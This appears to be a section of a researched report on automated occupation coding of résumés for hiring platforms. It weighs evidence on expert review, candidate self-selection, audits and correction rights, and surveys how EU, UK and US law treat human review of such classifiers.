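Langezaal and colleagues (2023) compared OPERAS's French, Dutch and Asian classifiers with German coders. They also estimated how much work OPERAS would save if coders accepted every code with a score of at least 95%.

| Coding list | Codes scoring 95% or more | Correct among these | Estimated workload reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French industries | 57.4% | 97.0% | 55.7% |
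| French occupations | 43.1% | 94.5% | 40.7% |
| ISCO-88 occupations | 21.5% | 94.6% | 20.4% |
| ISCO-68 occupations | 20.7% | 95.4% | 19.7% |

The estimated savings range from about 20% to 41% for occupations and reach 56% for industries. The French models, which had far more training examples than the other two, produced the largest savings. A platform with few expert-coded résumés should expect savings nearer the bottom of the range.

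The researchers did not time any coders. They estimated the work saved by multiplying the share of codes above the threshold by the share of those that were correct. This excludes wrong codes above the threshold, but coders wouldn't review those either, because the system would already have accepted them. The reduction in records reviewed would therefore be slightly larger than the estimate, at 43.1% for French occupations, and about 238 errors in every 10,000 records would go unreviewed.

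The threshold separated easy records from hard ones. The French occupation model was right on 68.8% of all records, which means it was right on only about 49% of those below the threshold. Even a fairly careless reviewer can improve the codes for those records.

In *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2025) tested the system with five French expert coders, who had between six months and 15 years of experience. Each coded 326 job descriptions by hand and another 326 with OPERAS, giving every job an occupation code and an industry code. OPERAS showed three suggested codes and the estimated chance that each was correct. The researchers matched the two sets for difficulty and varied which method came first.

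With OPERAS, the median time per job fell from 60.8 seconds to 38.0 (37.5%), and all five coders were faster. But a platform pays for the total time, which depends on the mean. The mean fell from 83.5 seconds to 62.9 (about 25%), and hard jobs still took a long time.

According to the later paper that introduced OPERAG, the suggestions saved this time "while maintaining outcome validity". The evidence that validity held is reasonable but incomplete. With OPERAS, the five coders' average agreement with the original survey's occupation codes rose from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.63, and it rose for every coder. They also changed 34% to 44% of the suggested occupation codes, so they weren't simply accepting every suggestion. But OPERAS was trained on the same survey, so its suggestions may have steered them towards that survey's conventions.

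The study doesn't report how well OPERAS alone would have done on the same jobs. In the 2023 test, OPERAS reached a kappa of 0.69 without human help, higher than the experts reached with it, but those jobs may have been easier because the test left out records too vague for a complete code. The experiment shows that suggestions help experts, but not whether the experts improved on the suggestions.

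The researchers also point out that the overall mix of broad occupation codes was about the same with and without OPERAS. That matters for a health study but would reassure a candidate less, because individual errors can cancel out in the totals. If a coder mistakes ten surgeons for physicians and ten physicians for surgeons, the totals don't change.

All five coders checked every suggestion, whatever its score, rather than using automatic acceptance, so the experiment doesn't show what the threshold and the suggestions would save together. Langezaal and colleagues expect coders to accept more suggestions, and so work faster, as they come to trust the system, but some of the extra speed might come from over-reliance. Langezaal and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model's plausible explanation could lead an expert to accept a wrong code.

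Asking coders for their own choice first might reduce that risk, though it worked only partly in the biography task. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2015) describes a planned experiment on this for the Bureau of Labor Statistics but reports no results. Crowd workers would code 24 fictional cases and see the suggestions either before or after they chose. Some would also see probabilities, and some would be told that the software makes mistakes.

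LinkedIn has similarly suggested standardized titles to people who post jobs. This is an example of suggestions being used in hiring, but it doesn't test whether they improved the codes.

### Asking the candidate

The candidate knows more about the job than any expert who reads the résumé. Survey researchers have tried letting people pick their own occupation from a short list, mainly to save money on coding.

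*Occupation coding during the interview* (Schierholz, Gensicke and Tschersich, 2016) describes a German telephone survey from late 2014 in which software suggested occupations during the call. The interviewer typed in the person's description of their job, and the software offered up to five job titles and the option "other occupation". Of the 1,064 people who described their job, 72.4% ended up with one of the suggested titles. Another 13.6% chose "other occupation", and for 10% the software found nothing to suggest. The question took 37 seconds on average.

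Two professional coders later coded the same descriptions without seeing what people had picked:

| Comparison | Same detailed code |
|---|---|
| First coder and the person's own choice | 61.8% |
| Second coder and the person's own choice | 66.2% |
| The two coders, for people who had picked a title | 65.8% |

So people matched the professionals about as often as the professionals matched each other. Two student assistants then checked the 368 cases in which at least one coder had disagreed with the person. Both assistants called the person's choice wrong in 23 cases, the first coder's code in 21 and the second coder's in 42. By that standard, people avoided clear mistakes about as well as the first coder and better than the second, although the first coder had more codes that both assistants found acceptable than people did.

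In one interview, a "vice director and teacher" picked elementary school teacher from the list, adding a detail the interviewer hadn't written down. But both professional coders chose a code for school managers, which wasn't on the list. Candidates can't confirm the right code if the software doesn't offer it, and the first coder's choice was missing from the list for 36% of respondents.

People also picked titles that were true but too general. A man who sold trucks chose "salesman", which belonged to a code for general retail, although vehicle sales had a separate code. Schierholz and colleagues recommend writing new answer options that describe the work more precisely, because the official titles weren't designed for this. Hanna could make the same mistake if the list offered "data specialist".

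Asking more questions rarely resolved the difficult cases. *Occupation Coding During the Interview* (2016), an appendix to the study, reports that when 145 people who had chosen "other occupation" got further lists, only 31 picked an occupation, and 24 of those choices disagreed with the first coder. Reading out a full official description didn't work well either, because people often misunderstood it. Candidates who choose "other occupation" should probably go to an expert.

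The interviewers influenced the results too. In a sample of 209 recordings, they read out the "other occupation" option to only 18% of people, and sometimes picked the title themselves. A website would show every option, but without an interviewer to explain them.

Longer lists have drawbacks too. When Tijdens let people search a tree of 1,603 occupations, 67% ticked one (*Self-identification of occupation in web surveys*, 2015). A newer tool that lets people look up their own occupation had a coding success rate of 86.8% among 1,195 adults in England (*Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding*, 2026).

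Surveys and hiring platforms differ most in their incentives. Survey respondents gain nothing from a better title, but a data entry keyer who picks "data scientist" on a hiring platform may appear in searches for better-paid jobs. Schierholz and colleagues describe a rule in a German coding manual that coders should choose the least professionalized of the plausible categories. Candidates have a reason to choose the most professionalized one, though none of these surveys can show how many would.

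The risk is smaller than it sounds, because candidates can already exaggerate in the titles they type. A platform could also limit the list to codes that fit the rest of the résumé, and ask an expert to check choices that the classifier scored low. The expert would have to use the whole résumé, or they would restore the error that Hanna had corrected.

The German Federal Employment Agency's job portal already uses something like candidate confirmation. It autocompletes what job seekers type and leads them to job titles from a database linked to occupation codes. Schierholz and colleagues mention the portal but don't report how accurate the resulting codes are.

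### Random audits of accepted codes

An audit can measure the errors above the threshold, which neither reviewers nor candidates would otherwise see. According to Measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics holds back a sample of cases and keeps reassessing them in case something unexpected happens.

In the example with 10,000 résumés, a platform with a threshold of 0.95 could have an expert check a random sample of 400 of the 4,000 accepted codes. This would take about nine hours at 83.5 seconds per code, the average for manual coding in the French experiment. If the expert found 12 errors, or 3%, the true error rate would probably be between 1.6% and 5.2%. A sample of this size is large enough to detect if a new version of the classifier makes several times as many confident errors, but not if it makes slightly more.

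The audit would directly fix only about 12 of the 120 errors, but it can help find more if those 12 have something in common. For example, if five of those 12 are résumés with the title "data specialist", the platform can check every accepted résumé with that title.

The sample has to include every occupation, because Hanna's résumé is filed under data entry keyers and a sample of data scientists would miss it. The experts should also assign their codes without seeing the accepted code, as the Bureau's regional experts did.

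Achananuparp and colleagues did something similar when they checked Lightcast's codes for online résumés. They found a serious problem, but they checked only the most popular codes and didn't use a random sample. Their check doesn't show how much regular audits would help candidates.

### Storing several codes

Sometimes more than one code is acceptable. In the German survey, the student assistants agreed that both professional coders had chosen acceptable codes for 137 people, and the two codes differed for 52 of them. When both codes are acceptable, it makes little sense to discard one and hide the person from every recruiter who searches for it.

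The software often has the information it needs to record more than one occupation. FewSOC, the method that Achananuparp and colleagues built for Lightcast's résumés, has the language model mark whether an entry mentions several roles. One worked example in its prompt is a "Stage manager, director, and owner" at the Old Vic theatre. The expected answer marks the entry as having several roles but gives it only the code for producers and directors.

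Official statistics offer a partial precedent for storing more than one code. The Department of Labor (2025) lists a classifier for its survey of jobs and wages that recommends up to two SOC codes to human coders, with a probability for each. On a hiring platform, Hanna might score 0.50 for data entry keyer and 0.40 for data scientist. Storing both codes would show her in searches for either job, though perhaps lower down in each.

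The extra codes would also put some people in the wrong searches. Suppose a platform adds a second code to 1,000 résumés, and it is correct for 300 people whose first code was wrong. Those 300 now appear in the right searches, but recruiters also see up to 700 résumés that don't belong. This may be a good trade, because a recruiter can skip an unsuitable candidate in seconds but can't consider one who never appears in the results. The trade gets worse with each code added, since later guesses are usually less accurate.

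Assigning several codes to a job is less useful when an employer screens by years of experience, because the platform would have to decide whether a job with two codes counts towards both occupations. Counting it towards both would credit some people with experience they don't have, but it would avoid rejecting someone like Hanna because of a guess.

Some hiring platforms already allow more than one label per candidate. Jobindex puts each CV in at least one category, and LinkedIn keeps many separate qualifications for each member. Neither company's published account compares this with storing a single code, so the benefit to candidates is still an inference.

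### Correction on request

A candidate who can see the stored code can ask the platform to change it, whatever score the classifier gave it. The Bureau's records don't show how well this would work, because an injured worker has little reason to care about the SOC code on the report. The argument for it in hiring is that candidates know what work they have done and have a reason to correct a wrong code.

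The page should show the occupation's name and a short description of the work, since few people would recognize a code such as 43-9021. It should also explain that recruiters search by this occupation. Otherwise, a candidate who sees a slightly wrong code might not bother to correct it.

Correcting codes only when candidates ask would take little staff time, but it would probably miss most errors. In the example, a threshold of 0.95 leaves 1,217 wrong codes. If one in ten of those candidates noticed and asked for a change, the platform would have about 122 requests to check, roughly two hours of work, and nearly 1,100 people would keep the wrong code. Asking candidates to confirm their code when they upload a résumé would reach far more of the people affected.

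Corrections also need to be fast, because one that takes three weeks may arrive after the job is filled. The platform could apply the candidate's choice immediately and have an expert check it later, though this would let some false claims through for a while. It should also keep the corrected code when it updates the classifier, or Hanna could fix her code in March and be coded as a data entry keyer again in April.

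## What the law requires of human review

Legislators wrote the rules on hiring software with scores and rejections in mind, not occupation codes. As of December 2026, none of the laws below clearly requires a person to check a candidate's code before a platform uses it. The EU may come closest when its AI Act starts to cover recruitment software in December 2027. Until then, the most useful right for someone like Hanna is the older right to correct inaccurate personal data.

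### Whether the EU would treat a classifier as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software for recruiting or selecting people, such as tools that place targeted job ads, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a listed system if its purpose is to perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for someone else's assessment, improve finished human work, or spot patterns in past decisions. A platform could argue that its classifier qualifies because it only tidies up data. Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, but under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, they must still register the system and document their judgment, which national authorities can ask to see.

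The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples that point both ways:

| Software | The Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Organizes CVs received for an opening into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Puts degrees into standard categories without weighing them | May be exempt |
| Searches profiles and CV databases for set criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
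| Ranks candidates for an employment agency, using CVs and occupational classifications | High-risk |
| Ranks vacancies for a candidate who runs the tool and alone sees the results | Outside the recruitment rules |

Classifying jobs into standard categories is much like classifying degrees, so a classifier on its own looks exempt. It no longer does once recruiters filter candidates by the code. When components work together, the Commission would assess them as one system, and a component loses its exemption if that system influences key aspects of a decision about a person. The Commission also counts analysis as filtering if it may restrict someone's access to certain jobs. A code that keeps Hanna out of every search for data scientists fits that description well.

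The exemption for the CV database is harder to reconcile with this. The Commission reasons that organizing CVs has no material impact on who gets selected. This is plausible if recruiters read every CV they received for the opening, but on a platform with millions of profiles, they read only those the search returns.

A platform's job feed also falls between two examples, because it serves the candidate but the platform controls it. A tool that the candidate starts and controls is outside the rules, while an agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk.

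The exemption never covers a system that performs profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance or interests. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because an evaluation has to involve some prediction, assessment or judgment. Copying the word "surgeon" into a database field probably isn't either. But a classifier that infers from "data specialist" and an insurer's name that Hanna enters data for a living is making a prediction about her. A platform that claimed the exemption would have to explain why this isn't profiling.

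Adding a human reviewer would not remove the platform from the high-risk category. In the Commission's draft view, human involvement can't change a system's purpose and at most helps show that the software's own task is narrow or preparatory.

All this could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a companion document, states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

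### What high-risk status would require

Providers of high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces a recital that urges them to avoid misleading statements. This partly addresses the warning from Singapore about platforms that overestimate their classifiers. But Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't choose the metric. A provider could declare a top-1 precision of 81% from a test on cleaned-up records and leave out the true positive rate for paralegals. The instructions also go to the company that uses the software, so a candidate may never see them.

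Human oversight has its own article. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a design that lets the people in charge do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
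- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the company using the system must also give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These rules do not require a person to check each code. The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. For an occupation classifier, a supervisor who watches the system and can step in might be enough, but that supervisor would be unlikely to notice an individual case such as Hanna's.

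Article 14 also warns against reviewers relying too much on the system, but not against their habit of replacing correct answers with wrong ones, which did more damage in the biography experiment by Peng and colleagues.

These duties start on 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates. Private companies' systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A platform could therefore launch a classifier in November 2027 and stay exempt until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include public employment services, must comply by August 2030 whether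 or not their design changes.

The Act can also apply to American and British companies. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that it covers companies outside the EU if the output of their system is used in the EU, for example to assess candidates based there.

The July amendment lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in AI systems generally. This change applies now and didn't have to wait until 2027. A platform could use such data to check whether its classifier misses candidates from one ethnic group more often than those from another, which nobody seems to have measured for occupation codes.

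### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A recital mentions online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what the article covers.

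In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score to decide about a contract. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score, much as a hiring platform would argue that recruiters make the decisions. Without the ruling, SCHUFA would not have owed people an explanation, and the bank could not have given them one.

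An exact occupation filter relies on the code even more heavily than the bank relied on the score, since it excludes every candidate with another code. The effect on the candidate is less comparable, because a refused loan is one identifiable loss, while missing a single search does very little harm. It's unclear whether a court would consider the combined effect of many missed searches. A significant effect would be much easier to show if a screening rule rejected Hanna for having too few years as a data scientist.

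If the ruling did cover occupation codes, a person would have to review the code itself, because checking the recruiter's shortlist would be too late for Hanna.

### Correcting a wrong code

Under the GDPR, Hanna can ask a platform for the data it holds about her, including her occupation code. She can have it correct anything inaccurate, whether or not anyone has made a decision about her. The platform normally has a month to respond. She can also ask it to restrict its use of the code while it checks whether the code is accurate. If it corrects the code, it must generally tell the companies that received the wrong one.

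A platform might object that the code is a prediction, not a fact. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that people can have profiles and scores corrected, as well as the data behind them. But they gave the example of a medical system that places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease, which isn't necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never develops it. A platform could likewise defend "97% likely to be a data entry keyer" as a correct statement about people with Hanna's job title. It would have more trouble defending "Occupation: data entry keyer", which is what a recruiter's filter uses.

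A code that is almost right would be harder to dispute. Hanna can easily show that she doesn't enter data for a living, but if the platform codes her as a statistician, she may have to argue a point that professional coders often disagree on.

The GDPR also requires companies to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, even if nobody complains. This duty supports random audits of accepted codes, although the regulation sets no maximum error rate.

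### The United Kingdom

British law has allowed more automation since February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Companies may generally let software alone make significant decisions, provided they inform the person affected and let them respond, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

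Under UK law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and companies must consider how far profiling shaped it. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts, so a British platform can more easily argue that the recruiter made the decision. Candidates still have the right to have inaccurate data corrected.

### State and city rules in the United States

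The main American rules apply to hiring software in general, and most of them don't require human review:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Not required |
| California civil rights rules | In force since October 2025 | No discriminatory use, four years of records | Not required |
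| Illinois, HB 3773 | In force since January 2026 | No discriminatory use, notice | Not required |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Compliance due by January 2027 | Notice, access to information, an opt-out in some cases | A human appeal can replace the opt-out |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Due to start in January 2027 | Notice, records, transparency about decisions | Included |

New York City's law covers software that produces a "score, classification, or recommendation" and substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An occupation code is a classification, but the city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so the law does not cover a recruiter's search through a résumé database. Where the law applies, auditors compare outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity, so a classifier that miscoded every group at the same rate would pass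 the audit.

Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

The discrimination rules in California and Illinois might apply if a classifier missed female surgeons more often than male ones. California's rules also cover software that only "facilitates" a human decision, so a platform couldn't avoid them by arguing that the recruiter made the decision. But a wrong code unrelated to a protected characteristic breaks neither state's rules.

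California's privacy rules on automated decision-making apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they don't cover a tool whose output a recruiter genuinely reviews. Separately, California residents can ask larger businesses to correct inaccurate personal information, and the state's privacy law counts inferences in a profile as personal information.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, postponed its effective date from February to June 2026, and then replaced it before it took effect, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)) and focuses on transparency, notice, records and human review (Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces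 2024 Rules* also lists correction rights.

The Colorado law applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, though a lawsuit by xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). An occupation filter might well meet that test. But the law defines an "adverse outcome" as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or worsens its terms (Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026)), and a recruiter who never saw Hanna may not have made a decision about her. The state's attorney general still has to write the detailed rules, which could settle this.

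### What counts as meaningful review

Regulators have tried to rule out reviewers who simply click "approve". Under the EU's 2018 guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. California's privacy rules similarly require a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

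Courts can check whether a company's description of its process is accurate. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

A reviewer of occupation codes would therefore need the whole résumé, descriptions of the occupations and the freedom to choose any code. A reviewer who sees only "data specialist" and the employer's name has no more evidence than the classifier received. These rules set no minimum time, but the French expert coders needed about a minute per job on average even with suggested codes, so a platform that allowed ten seconds would have difficulty showing that its review was meaningful.

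None of these tests requires reviewers to make the results more accurate. A trained reviewer with full authority could satisfy the law and still introduce more coding errors than they correct.

### Green's objection

Ben Green thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies then make flawed software look acceptable, because an agency can promise that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person can get the blame instead of those who chose the software.

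Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the proposal. He was writing about governments, and a private hiring platform has no obvious equivalent of public review.

His objection is strongest against laws that require less of a company once a human is involved, as California's privacy rules do. Such laws give a company a reason to add a reviewer whether or not the reviewer helps. The European Commission's draft avoids this because human involvement doesn't determine whether a system is high-risk. The AI Act also regulates accuracy directly, so it doesn't rely on the reviewer alone. However, a platform that wrongly exempts itself would escape both the accuracy and human oversight requirements unless an authority checked.

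Defenders of oversight can also reply that review has purposes besides accuracy. It gives candidates someone who will listen to them and makes someone answerable for the result. This is a good argument for letting Hanna talk to a person when she disputes her code, but a weaker one for having someone silently approve thousands of codes a day, since candidates never meet that person.

For occupation codes, Green's demand for evidence is fairly easy to meet. A platform can have experts code a few hundred résumés independently, then check its classifier's codes against theirs before and after review. If the reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, Green would have much less to object to. If they don't, the platform should change the review or drop it, even where it would legally count as meaningful.

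Green's alternative depends on institutions, which can also fail. New York City relied on outside audits and public summaries instead of individual reviewers, and its agency missed most of the possible violations that the state's auditors found.
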